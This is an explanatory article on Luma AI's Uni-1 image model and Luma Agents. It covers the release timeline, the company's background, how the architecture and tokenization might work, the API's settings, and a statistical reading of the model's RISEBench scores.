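# Luma's Uni-1 image model and Luma Agents

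## What did Luma release in 2026?

On 5 March 2026, Luma AI announced Uni-1, an AI model that creates and edits pictures from written instructions, and Luma Agents, a product for advertising agencies and studios that turns a written brief into finished pictures, video and sound. The company, based in Palo Alto, California, had until then sold mainly video-generation software. It groups both products under the name Unified Intelligence, its label for models that handle several media in one network. Luma says Uni-1 plans a picture in text and then draws it without a second model.

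### From announcement to developer access

Luma released Uni-1 more than two weeks after announcing it, though press accounts often treat the two as one event. In its 5 March press release, *Luma Launches Luma Agents Powered by Unified Intelligence for Creative Work*, Luma AI presented the agents as already at work in the advertising groups Publicis Groupe and Serviceplan Group. It introduced Uni-1 further down, as the first model of the new family. The public could not yet try it. The Decoder's *Luma AI's Uni-1 could be the first real challenger* (2026) reported on 8 March that Luma had announced no price and that Uni-1 would "soon" reach users through Luma Agents and an interface for developers. The wait is a little puzzling, because Luma had also said that the agents ran on Unified Intelligence. Perhaps Uni-1 was already doing some of the planning inside the agents before customers could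 choose it to make images, but this is not clear from the launch material.

Uni-1 opened to the public on Sunday 22 March, according to VentureBeat, and The Decoder updated its article the next day to say so. Anyone could then type a request on Luma's website and get a picture for free, but developers still had to wait. The Decoder cautioned that its own test image had gone through a Luma agent, so the model alone might give somewhat different results.

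Luma AI gave developers access on 5 May, with *Introducing the Uni-1.1 API* (2026). An API (application programming interface) lets one company's software send requests to another's, so a design website could now offer Uni-1 pictures under its own brand. Developers could use the API to make a new image from text, with up to nine reference images to fix a person, product or style, or to change an existing image with a plain-language instruction, such as a request for a new background or softer light. Luma sold the updated model in two versions, Uni-1.1 and Uni-1.1 Max, and named the stock-media company Envato and the image-tool maker Krea among the first customers. In the same post, Luma wrote that Uni-1 had "launched last month", which would mean April, but the two March reports are better evidence of the launch date because they were written at the time.

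Luma AI had apparently not released a later version of Uni-1 by late November 2026. Its home page, *Luma is your creative partner*, still listed Uni-1 as the image model, alongside Ray3.2, a video model from June.

### How a 3D-scanning company came to make images

Luma began with 3D scanning. Amit Jain, who had worked on the Vision Pro headset at Apple, and Alex Yu, an AI researcher from Berkeley, started the company in 2021. Their phone app turned ordinary photographs of an object into a 3D picture of it and attracted millions of users. Luma had 24 employees when the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $43 million investment in January 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Luma, developer of generative AI models that create 3D objects, raises $43M* (2024). Luma had also just released Genie, which made 3D objects from written descriptions.

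Luma's research staff were unusually strong for a company of its size. In its post on the investment, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) named Matthew Tancik, who helped create neural radiance fields, a way of rebuilding a 3D scene from photographs. It also named Jiaming Song, who led work on DDIM, a method that speeds up image generation.

Luma's focus shifted to video in June 2024, when the company launched Dream Machine, a service that makes short clips from text or a still picture. Six months later the service had more than 25 million registered users, according to a Luma statement that Amazon (2024) published. Luma's scanning product got worse as a result of the shift. Radiance Fields, a website that covers 3D capture, reports that waiting times for scans grew from minutes to as long as a week, that uploads appeared to stop working in November 2024, and that Luma closed Genie on 1 January 2026.

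Luma's video models are called Ray. Ray3 came out on 18 September 2025, at first only on Dream Machine and in Adobe's image and video app, Firefly. It made clips of up to ten seconds, and Adobe (2025) described it as built on "a new multimodal reasoning system". So Luma was already promoting a model that reasons about requests half a year before Uni-1. Luma also had an earlier series of image models named Photon, which SiliconANGLE's *Multimodal AI developer Luma AI raises $900M in funding* (2025) described as a low-cost alternative to better-known generators.

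That article covered a $900 million investment in Luma, announced on 19 November 2025. Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia had unveiled six months earlier, led the round, and the chipmaker AMD and Andreessen Horowitz took part. Bloomberg Law's *Saudi's Humain Backs AI Video Startup Luma at $4 Billion Value* (2025) put the valuation at $4 billion, while SiliconANGLE, citing the broadcaster CNBC, reported "more than $4 billion". Capelouto (2026), in *Luma AI launching robotics lab anyone can use*, repeated the $900 million and $4 billion figures for the news site Semafor the following June. In December 2024 Luma had put its total funding at $80 million, so unless it raised undisclosed money in between, more than nine-tenths of everything it has raised came from this round.

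Humain, a Luma shareholder, also does business with the company. In its 2025 funding statement, *AGI is multimodal and reality is the dataset of AGI*, Luma said that the two would build Project Halo, a two-gigawatt computing cluster due for completion in 2028 or 2029. Bloomberg Law described Luma as the anchor customer of a large Humain data centre. Humain also uses Luma's products and appears in the customer list on Luma's home page, but because of these ties its listing should carry less weight than an unconnected client's.

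Luma's staff numbers are less certain. In November 2025, Luma said it had "over 130" staff. In March 2026, VentureBeat described it as a 150-person startup in San Francisco, but Luma and Capelouto both place the company in Palo Alto, so VentureBeat's headcount may also be imprecise.

### The terms

The Decoder tests image models by asking for a picture of a horse riding an astronaut, a request that can illustrate most of the technical terms that recur in accounts of Uni-1. Models that rely on familiar patterns tend to put the astronaut on top, because pictures of people riding horses are common and pictures of the reverse are very rare.

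A *token* is a small unit of text or image that a model reads or produces. A text token is a word or part of one, so "astronaut" might be one token or two. An image token represents a small part of the visual content. Luma AI bills every image as 2,000 tokens, according to its product page, *UNI-1*, but the number the model uses internally may differ.

A *diffusion model* starts from random noise, like the static on an old television, and removes a little of it at each of many steps, guided by the request. If the request is for a horse and an astronaut, both appear as vague blobs and then sharpen together. The well-known image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion work this way.

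An *autoregressive model* produces its output one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Language models write sentences this way. In a picture, once the model has produced the tokens for the horse, it chooses those for the astronaut based on them. Generation is slower because the tokens have to come in sequence. *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, a 2026 paper on such systems, notes this drawback and adds that the design makes it hard to draw on the strengths of diffusion.

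*Chained models* are separate models that software links together. In OpenAI's DALL·E 3, the usual example, the language model GPT-4 rewrote the user's request into a longer description, and a separate model drew from that description. If the rewrite made it unclear who was riding whom, the second model could not recover that detail. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, recalls a known failure of this kind, in which such systems drew elephants when the user had asked for none. It says the fault was much harder to trace with two models involved.

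A *unified model* is one network that both interprets images and generates them. The same network could look at a photograph and answer which of two figures is the rider, and could also draw the scene. Luma's own definition is narrower, because it requires all media to share one interleaved sequence of tokens. Researchers use the word more loosely. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts unified models into three types:

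- models that predict text and image tokens alike, one after another;
- models in which a single network processes both, but produces the image by diffusion;
- models in which a network that understands images and text passes its internal representation of the request to a diffusion network, which draws.

The last type is close to a chain, but its parts pass along richer information than a rewritten sentence. The classification is also unsettled. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) classifies a model named Bagel as diffusion, while the earlier paper classifies it as a mixture of diffusion and autoregression. For Uni-1, the important point is that a model can be unified without being autoregressive.

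*Reasoning tokens* are text that a model generates to plan an answer. For the horse and the astronaut, the model might generate "astronaut on hands and knees, saddle on the spacesuit, horse seated above" before the first image token. Luma's price list includes "text and thinking" output, so customers pay for this text as well as for the picture.

An *agent* is a system in which a model plans steps, uses tools or other models, checks the results and continues. For example, if a user asks for five variations of a sneaker advertisement in two formats, the agent writes detailed instructions, sends them to an image model, checks the images and requests a new version of any that don't meet the brief. In *Welcome To Luma Agents*, Barona promotes this to users as a way to avoid writing page-long prompts.

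### Luma's argument for one network

On its technical page, *UNI-1*, Luma explains why it built the model. Over three years, the company had moved from scene reconstruction to 3D objects to video diffusion, using more data and computing power each time. It concluded that this approach was limited because "generation without understanding can only go so far."

Luma's argument for the slogan is roughly that a model trained only on pictures and video learns what scenes look like, but many requests also require reasoning, such as working out what a room will look like in thirty years or which of two figures carries the other. A separate language model can do this reasoning, but it has to pass its conclusions to the image model in a message, which loses context. A single network that learns both skills avoids this handoff. Luma also claims that learning to draw improves a model's ability to interpret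 images, and calls unified intelligence "the path to general intelligence".

Luma's theory predates Uni-1. The company wrote that "multimodality is critical for intelligence" in *Announcing Genie 1.0 and Luma’s Series B*, when its main product still made 3D objects. To support the claim of a ceiling, the technical page offers only an analogy with the human brain and results on two benchmarks, one for each direction of the claim. It includes no measurement of the ceiling itself, such as a curve on which larger diffusion models stop improving. The benchmark results can show that Uni-1 is good at certain tasks, but not that a diffusion model with a capable language model in front of it would have failed at them.

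Luma's own product also does not fully fit the argument. In its press release of 5 March, Luma objects to systems that link separate models for text, images and video, then lists the models among which Luma Agents divide their work, including Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 for video and ElevenLabs' voice models. Uni-1 produces only text and still images, so a campaign with film and sound has to use other companies' models or Luma's separate Ray models. Luma says it plans to extend the unified family to further media. Until it does, Luma Agents are chained models with a shared planner and a shared memory of the project, which may well be an improvement on older chains but is not the single network Luma argues for.

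### How new was the approach?

Uni-1 is autoregressive, which distinguishes it from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion but, as The Decoder pointed out, not from Google's Nano Banana Pro or OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Two weeks after The Decoder made that point, VentureBeat called Uni-1 a "genuine architectural departure" from the diffusion method behind nearly every major image model and wrote of Luma's "head start" on the unified architecture. Luma had encouraged this reading by describing Unified Intelligence as a move beyond the industry's prevailing approach. The same VentureBeat article compared Uni-1 with GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Nano Banana models, but used two older systems, DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen 3, as examples of the chaining that Uni-1 replaces.

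The evidence is strongest for OpenAI. In March 2025, a year before Uni-1, OpenAI (2025) stated in a safety document that the image generation in its GPT-4o model was autoregressive and built into ChatGPT, unlike the diffusion-based DALL·E. The model may also use some diffusion. A sample picture in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows a whiteboard diagram that leads from tokens through a transformer (the type of network behind language models) and then a diffusion stage to pixels. Interconnects guessed at the same arrangement. The diagram is only a hint, however, and these documents describe an earlier model than GPT Image 1.5.

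The label for Google's model comes from The Decoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which uses Nano Banana Pro's official name, says that the model builds on the general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro and belongs to a family of "natively multimodal, reasoning models". It does not say whether the model generates pixels by autoregression or diffusion. Google was clearly earlier than Luma, though, with the feature Luma advertises most, a reasoning step before rendering. The Decoder reported when Nano Banana Pro came out that it performs this step and checks details such as lighting and camera angle.

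Research groups had used this approach before either company. heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* traces the autoregressive method back to Google's Parti of 2022, which produced weaker images. Chameleon and Emu3, both from 2024, process text and images as tokens in one network, the design Luma describes for Uni-1. By May 2025 there was enough such work for a survey, *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*, although its conclusion still called the field "in its infancy".

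Uni-1 was a departure for Luma, which had previously worked on video diffusion, and it made Luma one of the few small companies with a commercial model of this kind. It did not open a new direction for the industry, and the industry has not since settled on pure autoregression. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026), from July, learns images, video and audio in one architecture but uses flow models, which are closely related to diffusion. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), from September, takes in text, images, video and 3D. World Labs describes it as an "autoregressive diffusion transformer", which combines the two methods that VentureBeat had contrasted in March.

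## How does Uni-1 turn a request into an image?

Luma has disclosed what type of network Uni-1 is, but very little about its parts. On its technical page, Luma describes a decoder-only autoregressive transformer in which text and images form "a single interleaved sequence", as both input and output. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, and a mechanism called attention lets it draw on information from other positions at each position in the sequence. "Decoder-only" means that one stack of layers both reads the request and produces the answer, while some older designs used a separate network to read the request. "Interleaved" means that text and images can alternate, as in an illustrated book.

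### One sequence for words and pictures

An autoregressive model gives a whole sequence a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on all the earlier ones:

p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x is the sequence, xₜ is the token at position t, and ∏ₜ means "multiply over all positions". The model generates a sequence by picking each new token according to these probabilities. In Uni-1, some tokens are text and others are parts of a picture.

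Luma's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, includes a sample request with two reference images. The instruction is to take the colour palette from the first and the composition from the second, and to create a portrait of a jazz musician in a smoky club. The sequence for this request would contain five parts:

x = (A, B, I, R, Y)

A and B are the tokens of the two reference images, I is the instruction, R is the model's reasoning text and Y is the portrait. The user supplies A, B and I, so the model only has to produce the rest:

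p(R, Y | A, B, I) = p(R | A, B, I) × p(Y | A, B, I, R)

Each factor on the right is again a product over single tokens, so every token of the portrait depends on both reference images, the instruction and the plan. In a chained system that passes only a written description to its image model, the portrait would depend on the references only through that description.

The order of the five parts is an assumption, because Luma has not published it. Luma does say that the model reasons "before and during" image synthesis, so some of R may fall between stretches of Y. If the internal token counts matched the 2,000 per image that Luma bills, the two references would fill roughly 4,000 positions and the instruction about 30.

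An autoregressive model normally needs a new forward pass, or run of data through the network, for each token it generates, because each token depends on the earlier ones. A transformer can process a whole sequence in one pass only during training, when all the tokens already exist. Luma AI wrote in its March press release that Uni-1 can reason in language and render in pixels "within the same forward pass", which does not fit this design. Luma probably means that the same network does both jobs.

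The post introducing the API is no clearer. Luma AI wrote there that the model settles the structure of a brief "before generating a single pixel", but wrote in the next sentence that visual thinking and language reasoning happen "together, not in sequence". The technical page's wording, "before and during", is the easiest to reconcile with a model that produces one token at a time.

### The ageing pianist

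According to Luma, the model decomposes the instruction, resolves constraints, plans the composition and then renders. Luma's most detailed example is a series of six pictures in which a man grows old at the same piano. The user's storyboard shows him as a boy at his first lessons, a teenager, a young man, a father playing for his child, a middle-aged man and an old man. The camera angle must stay the same while the piano and the room visibly age. The user ends with a separate instruction for the first frame, in which the boy carefully presses the keys in a sunlit room, his mother watches beside him, and the camera faces him "as if on the piano".

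Luma shows the request and the result but not the reasoning text in between, so the following account of the four steps is a reconstruction.

1. To decompose the instruction, the model has to separate what applies to the whole series (the camera angle, the piano, the room) from what belongs to this frame (the boy, the mother, the sunlight). It also has to leave out the five later ages, which the same message describes at length.
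2. Some of the constraints pull against each other. A camera on top of an upright piano would look the boy in the face but show little of the instrument, so the model needs an angle that shows both. The storyboard also asks for the "same" piano throughout and for a worn one at the end, which works if the instrument stays and only its condition changes.
3. Planning the composition means giving everything a place. In Luma's example the mother sits to the boy's right, a small framed picture hangs behind them and the light comes from the left. These choices matter more than they would in a single picture, because five more frames have to repeat them.
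4. To render, the model produces the image tokens, and some further process turns them into pixels.

The model also returned a paragraph of text with the first frame. It describes a white upright piano, the boy's light blue shirt, the mother's patterned skirt and a camera slightly below eye level. The paragraph reads like a caption for a finished picture rather than a plan for one. The user wanted sunlight to spill across the room, but the model described it as "dimly lit".

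The user had done a good part of the planning by dividing a life into stages and writing out the first frame. A request for "a pianist's life in six pictures" would have been a harder test of the model's planning. The Decoder lists the third frame as "newlywed", but the storyboard has only a passionate young man at that point, so either a later instruction or the model itself added the marriage.

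The Decoder also reported that the whole series came from a single reference image, whereas Luma's page shows a text request for the first frame. Both could be right if the first picture then served as the reference for the other five. In that case, the sequence for the teenager would begin with the tokens of the boy's picture, and the model could use them to match the piano's position and the camera's height. Luma's argument for one sequence is most convincing here, because the tokens describe one particular picture out of the many that would fit a phrase such as "slightly below eye level".

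But the formula doesn't guarantee that the model will keep the angle. The model has to learn to do this in training, and it can fail. Luma chose the six frames for its website, so they don't show how often the model fails.

A standard autoregressive model cannot go back and change a token, so an early error in a picture stays and influences everything generated after it. Roebuck writes in *What Is the Uni-1 API?*, an article in Luma's help centre, that Uni-1 can "evaluate its own outputs during the creation process". That would help only if the model could also correct or restart a picture, and the article does not explain how it would do either.

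### What Luma has not published

Outsiders could not rebuild Uni-1, or even estimate its running costs with any confidence, from what Luma has disclosed. The main gaps are these:

- The parameter count, meaning the number of adjustable values in the network and the usual measure of its size. Luma has also not explained whether Uni-1.1 Max is a larger network or the same one with more computation per picture. Luma's *FAQ* for developers says only that Max "produces higher-quality output".
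- The method that turns pixels into tokens and back.
- Whether a diffusion stage finishes the image. ComfyUI's *Luma Uni-1 is now available via Partner Nodes*, from a company that offers the model in its own software, states that Uni-1 "isn't a diffusion model". This describes the main network and does not exclude a separate diffusion stage that converts its tokens to pixels.
- The training data. Luma says that Hollywood cinematographers, visual-effects artists and other artists collaborated on the training, but it names no datasets.
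- The computing power that went into training.

Summify's *Amit Jain from Luma AI on Unified Intelligence Systems*, an automatic summary of a recorded Stanford lecture by Luma's chief executive, mentions about 30 petabytes of data ready for training, Nvidia's H100 chips with the newer GB300 to follow, and later training stages that use customers' preferences and human annotations. These details concern Luma's training in general, not Uni-1 in particular. The summary is also unreliable on details, since it dates the release of Dream Machine to March 2024, three months too early.

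### How pixels could become tokens

Of these gaps, the conversion between pixels and tokens probably matters most to users, because it limits how much fine detail an image can keep and affects how long the image takes to generate. Other groups have documented several ways to do this conversion, but their systems are not evidence of what Luma chose.

One option is *discrete* tokens. The system divides a picture into small patches and replaces each with the closest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. The model can then choose image tokens the same way it chooses words. Chameleon and Emu3, the two research models from 2024, work this way. The drawback is that many different patches are replaced with the same entry.

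Jiaming Song, one of Luma's own researchers, has put numbers on this loss. Song, in *New Pre-training Paradigms from a Inference-First Perspective*, a set of slides that appears to predate Uni-1, considers a video token that stands for a block of 8 × 8 pixels over four frames. The block has 256 pixels with three colour values of 8 bits each, or 6,144 bits in all. A codebook with 32,768 entries needs only 15 bits to identify an entry, so the token compresses the block about 410 times:

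(4 × 8 × 8) × 3 × 8 / 15 = 409.6

The alternative is a *continuous* token, which is a short list of numbers with no codebook behind it. In Song's example it has eight numbers of 16 bits each, and the compression is much milder:

(4 × 8 × 8) × 3 × 8 / (16 × 8) = 48

A still picture has only one frame, so both ratios fall to a quarter, but the continuous token still has about 8.5 times as much room as the discrete one. Song calls the heavier compression a "fundamental flaw" of discrete tokens and shows a reconstructed picture in which the people are no longer recognizable. An advertiser who needs a particular actor's face or the small print on a bottle would notice that loss.

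Continuous tokens have a different problem. The model cannot pick one from a list, so it needs another way to produce the numbers. Sun, Bao and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research, keep one transformer and one sequence but give the network two ways to finish each step:

- for text, xᵢ = Sample(softmax(hᵢWᵥ))
- for images, xᵢ = Diffusion(hᵢ)

In both lines, hᵢ is the transformer's internal state at position i, after it has processed everything earlier. For text, the matrix Wᵥ converts this state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model samples a token. For images, a diffusion process guided by hᵢ produces the next continuous token. The model is still autoregressive because each token depends on the earlier ones, as in the general formula. Luma's term "autoregressive" is therefore compatible with both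 continuous tokens and diffusion.

Diffusion is slower because, as Song points out, it needs many passes to reach a good result, while a discrete token takes one pass through the transformer.

Hybrid designs drop token-by-token generation of the picture. In Transfusion, by Zhou, Yu and colleagues, one transformer predicts text token by token but removes noise from all the continuous parts of an image together. Bagel and World Labs' Atlas also combine autoregression with diffusion. Another possibility, shown on OpenAI's whiteboard, is that an autoregressive network plans the picture in tokens and a diffusion network turns them into pixels.

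Luma's press release mentions a "shared token space" for language and images, and Roebuck writes that Uni-1 uses the same token-by-token prediction as large language models. Taken at face value, these descriptions suggest that Uni-1 uses discrete tokens, perhaps with a diffusion stage at the end to restore detail. Transfusion's method fits the descriptions poorly because it does not produce an image in sequence.

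But Luma's staff have also argued against discrete tokens. Song's slides do so, and according to Summify, Jain said that text is best encoded discretely and images in a continuous space. Song prefers to keep refinement steps but use far fewer of them, and the slides present a Luma method for this, Inductive Moment Matching. A model that uses continuous tokens and refines each one very briefly would follow naturally from that research, but it is not known whether Uni-1 works this way.

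### Training media and output media

Uni-1 may have learned from more kinds of media than it can produce. In a TechCrunch interview reposted by poweredbyai.app as *Luma launches creative AI agents powered by its new ‘Unified Intelligence’ models*, Jain said Luma had trained the model on audio, video, images, language and spatial reasoning. Wilser's *Unified Intelligence and the Future of Creative AI*, the notes to a podcast with Luma's chief operating officer, Caroline Ingeborn, gives a shorter list, describing Uni-1.1 as "trained on both image and text".

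Both accounts may be accurate. Jain could have meant the whole Unified Intelligence family, or Luma could have used all the media early in training and then focused on pictures and text. Jain is in a better position to know than the writer of podcast notes, but Luma's technical page does not settle the question.

The output, text and still images, is much better documented. Luma's developer page *Models* lists only image generation and image editing for Uni-1. The model can write text, as the reply about the pianist shows, but the API returns only an image file.

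Training on video could still improve a model's images. Video shows how a room looks as the light changes or how an object looks from another angle, and a model could use this knowledge without producing video itself. Luma has not published a comparison of Uni-1 trained with and without video, so the effect of video on its images is unknown.

### What users can control

The developer documentation sets these limits for Uni-1.1 and Uni-1.1 Max, which accept the same settings:

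| Setting | What the API accepts |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction | 1 to 6,000 characters |
| Reference images for a new picture | up to 9 |
| Reference images for an edit | up to 8, plus the picture to edit |
| Shape of a new picture | nine ratios, from 3:1 (very wide) to 1:3 (very tall) |
| Shape of an edited picture | same width and height as the original |
| Style | automatic, or manga (for new pictures, upright formats only) |
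| Web search | on or off |
| Result | one PNG or JPEG file per request |

Users control the result mostly through the wording of the prompt. Uni-1 has no slider for how closely the result should follow a reference image, so users have to give each picture a role. Roebuck suggests, for instance, naming one image as the colour palette, another as the lighting and a third as the composition. Roebuck also recommends exact descriptions, such as "warm copper-red hair color and freckle pattern", when a reference seems to have little effect.

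Luma AI says on its product page that users can also doodle on a picture to direct an edit, or make a collage to show where each element should go. The API has no separate input for sketches, and the design does not need one because a drawing can enter the sequence as image tokens, like any photograph.

Luma's *Image editing* says that the model will preserve whatever the user does not mention in an edit request. But the API does not accept masks, which in other software mark the area that may change, so a user cannot lock a face or a logo in place. In a troubleshooting list, Roebuck advises users whose edited picture looks "completely different from the source" to state what must stay the same as well as what should change. Evidently, the model usually preserves unmentioned details, but the software does not guarantee that it will.

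If the user turns on web search, the system looks for pictures of a real landmark or product before generating an image, which adds a few seconds. Luma's API post also lists "prompt enhancement" among the built-in functions but doesn't specify which model does it. VentureBeat's *Luma AI launches Uni-1, a model that outscores Google and OpenAI* claims that Uni-1 entirely removes the separation between understanding and creation. That claim can hold if Uni-1 improves the request itself, but not entirely if a separate language model rewrites it first.

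A newer function, Uni-1 Layerize, splits an image into as many as ten transparent layers and fills in the background behind the objects, according to *Luma Uni-1*, a guide from Scenario, a company that resells the model. In Scenario's test with a toy-shop window, it returned seven layers, including a robot, a kite and a rocking horse, but put three teddy bears on one layer. Scenario warns that small objects close together may stay merged. Luma's own list of models for developers does not include Layerize, and it is unclear whether the function uses the same network as Uni-1.

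Luma says Uni-1 takes about 31 seconds to generate an image. This is probably a typical time rather than a guaranteed one, since Luma's developer FAQ gives a range of 15 to 60 seconds in one answer and 30 to 60 in others. If each image took 2,000 tokens, Uni-1 would be generating about 65 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a language model. That speed is consistent with token-by-token generation but doesn't prove it.

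Luma's documents conflict on whether users can reproduce an image. Roebuck recommends saving the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in generation, so that the same request gives a consistent picture. The developer FAQ says there is no public seed setting and the same request will not reliably produce the same image. The FAQ is almost certainly right, because the API's full list of settings has no seed. For a consistent look across several pictures, the FAQ recommends reusing the same reference images.

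Luma's API post advertises lettering in Chinese, Japanese and Arabic scripts, but the FAQ recommends writing requests in English because other languages give less reliable results. The FAQ also says lettering works best below about 20 characters.

### Follow-up instructions

Luma has given conflicting accounts of whether Uni-1 can work on an image across several prompts. In March, The Decoder reported Luma's claim that the model could refine a subject over several turns while keeping the context. In its May API post, Luma likewise said that the model "holds visual continuity across turns". Yet the FAQ on Luma's product page still listed "multi-turn capabilities" as a future addition in early December 2026.

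The FAQ may be out of date, since the same page invites developers to join a waiting list for the API just below a link to the API itself. But the developer documentation gives the FAQ some support, because an image request has no field for earlier messages. A developer can send the last picture back with a new instruction, but the model will not receive the user's earlier instructions unless the developer repeats them. If the user first asked for an empty street and then for warmer light, the second request would include the picture of the street but not the instruction to keep it empty.

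The product page also lists returning several images at once as a future addition, and the API still returns one per request. Luma's storyboard tool, Luma Scenes, runs on Uni-1 and seems to make several at once already. Luma's announcement says the tool creates all the key frames of a video "together, in one context", so that the look and spatial layout stay consistent throughout. Luma may be using a version of the model that developers can't access yet. The tool could also make the frames one by one and pass the earlier ones along as references, which any developer can already do.

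## Does reasoning first make images more accurate?

Image models that plan in text before they draw tend to make more accurate pictures than the same models without the planning, but Luma has not published that comparison for Uni-1. Luma's evidence is a score on RISEBench, a public test of image edits that require reasoning. Uni-1 came first in Luma's own comparison in March 2026, by a margin too small to mean much. In October it came sixth among 19 proprietary models on a larger version of the test. Both results measure how well Uni-1 makes such edits, but not how much reasoning first helps.

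### How RISEBench scores an edit

*Envisioning Beyond the Pixels* (2025) introduced RISEBench as a set of 360 tasks that researchers had put together by hand. Each task consists of a picture and an instruction, and the model has to work out what the edited picture should show. There are four categories:

- temporal (85 tasks), such as fruit rotting or a child growing up;
- causal (90 tasks), such as what a collision does to a car;
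- spatial (100 tasks), such as how an object looks from another side or how its parts fit together;
- logical (85 tasks), such as mazes, Sudoku and tic-tac-toe.

One of the paper's examples of causal reasoning is ice cream melting in the sun. If a model is given a picture of a cone on a café table and asked to show the same scene after an hour of sunshine, it has to infer the melting, because the instruction doesn't mention it. GPT-4.1, a language model, then gives the result three grades, each from 1 to 5.

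The first grade, instruction reasoning, depends on whether the ice cream has melted as it should. The judge checks this against a description of the right answer, or against a reference picture if the answer is hard to describe. The second, appearance consistency, depends on whether the table, the cone and the background are unchanged. The third, visual plausibility, depends on whether the puddle looks real. The task counts as solved only if all three grades are 5. A model that melts the ice cream perfectly but also changes the tablecloth might get 5, 4 and 5, and would fail.

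Logical tasks have no plausibility grade because images such as Sudoku grids don't need to look like photographs. Their consistency grade is either 1 or 5.

A RISEBench score therefore measures careful drawing as well as reasoning. The second grade in particular favours models that edit the original image over chained systems that redraw the whole scene from a description.

The judge also makes mistakes. When six human experts graded 100 of the same outputs, GPT-4.1's grades differed from theirs by an average of 0.5 for reasoning, 0.7 for consistency and 0.4 for plausibility. It was most reliable at the extremes. For reasoning, the experts averaged 4.7 where it gave a 5 and 1.1 where it gave a 1. Its middle grades were further from the experts', but they matter less because only a 5 counts.

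The best model of 2025 on this test, the image generator in GPT-4o, solved only 28.9% of all tasks and 10.6% of the logical ones.

### Luma's lead in March

On its technical page, under the heading "Thinking Improves Visual Generation", Luma AI claims state-of-the-art results on RISEBench. According to VentureBeat's description of Luma's chart, Uni-1 had the highest overall score, 0.51, which means it solved 51% of the tasks. Nano Banana 2 scored 0.50, Nano Banana Pro 0.49, and GPT Image 1.5 0.46.

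One point on 360 tasks is about four tasks, so Uni-1 solved roughly 184 and Nano Banana 2 roughly 180. The standard error measures how far a score would typically move if the test had contained a different 360 tasks of the same kind:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.51 × 0.49 / 360) ≈ 0.026

Here p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. The standard error is 2.6 points for each model. For the gap between two models, it would be about 3.7 points if their results were unrelated. The true figure is lower because both models attempted the same tasks and tend to fail the same hard ones. But even if Uni-1 and Nano Banana 2 had different outcomes on only 36 of the 360 tasks, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.7 points, so a one-point lead is too small to show that Uni-1 is the better model.

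Its five-point lead over GPT Image 1.5 is more suggestive, though still not conclusive.

Luma's case looks better in the individual categories. On spatial tasks, Uni-1 scored 0.58 and Nano Banana 2 scored 0.47. With 100 tasks, the standard error of that gap is up to 7 points, so the 11-point lead could be luck. On logical tasks, Uni-1 scored 0.32, GPT Image 1.5 scored 0.15 and Qwen-Image-2, an image model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.17. Uni-1 solved about 27 of the logical puzzles and GPT Image 1.5 solved about 13, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

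In its chart caption, VentureBeat credited Uni-1 with the lead only overall and on spatial and logical tasks, though it also described the results as state-of-the-art "across the board". The published figures imply that Uni-1 solved about 56% of the temporal and causal tasks combined.

*SenseNova-U1* (2026), a technical report published in May on an open model of the same name, also includes RISEBench scores. It lists GPT Image 1.5 at 50.0% and Nano Banana Pro at 47.2%, the reverse of their order in Luma's chart. GPT Image 1.5's score is four points higher than in Luma's chart, a difference of about 14 tasks, which is several times Uni-1's lead over Nano Banana 2.

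Uni-1's leads in individual categories are just as uncertain. In the May figures, GPT Image 1.5 solved 62% of the spatial tasks, more than Uni-1's 58% in Luma's chart. Nano Banana Pro solved 37.6% of the logical tasks, or 32 puzzles, compared with Uni-1's 27. Results from different organizations aren't strictly comparable, because an image model can return a different picture each time and Luma's page doesn't name the judge. Still, the figures give little reason to think that Uni-1 was clearly ahead of its rivals in March.

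In the same report, the ranking also depends on how carefully a model draws. Nano Banana Pro averaged 77.0 out of 100 for instruction reasoning, compared with 69.7 for GPT Image 1.5. But GPT Image 1.5 was better at keeping the rest of the picture unchanged, scoring 92.5 for consistency against 85.5, and it solved more tasks overall.

### The larger test in October

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, expanded the test to 1,000 tasks under the name RISEBench++ and ran 58 systems on it, including Uni-1. The test now has 200 tasks in each of four categories: temporal, causal, spatial and logical. Another 100 counterfactual tasks involve imagining a world with different rules or correcting something impossible in a picture, and 100 hybrid tasks require the model to carry out three to five instructions in turn. Every task is in both English and Chinese.

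In one hybrid task, the model has to move a clock forward an hour, turn the whole clock upside down and then turn the minute hand clockwise through 3,600 degrees. That is ten full turns, so the minute hand ends where it started. If the hands are linked as on a real clock, the hour hand moves forward ten hours. A clock that began at three would go to four and finish at two, upside down. A mistake at any step spoils the later ones, and two of the open models in the researchers' examples also produced visibly worse pictures with each edit.

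The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in all three sets of results.

| Model | RISEBench, Luma's figures (March) | RISEBench, SenseNova figures (May) | RISEBench++, English (October) | RISEBench++, Chinese (October) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | – | – | 56.6 | 55.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 49 | 47.2 | 54.6 | 51.4 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 50 | – | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| Uni-1 | 51 | – | 45.2 | 48.6 |
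| GPT Image 1.5 | 46 | 50.0 | 40.6 | 37.1 |

With 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points for a score and at most about 2.2 points for the gap between two scores. In English, Uni-1 is therefore clearly behind Nano Banana Pro and probably behind Nano Banana 2, the two Google models it had narrowly beaten in Luma's chart. It is one of five models that scored between 44% and 48%, too close to rank. OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2 has the highest score of the five.

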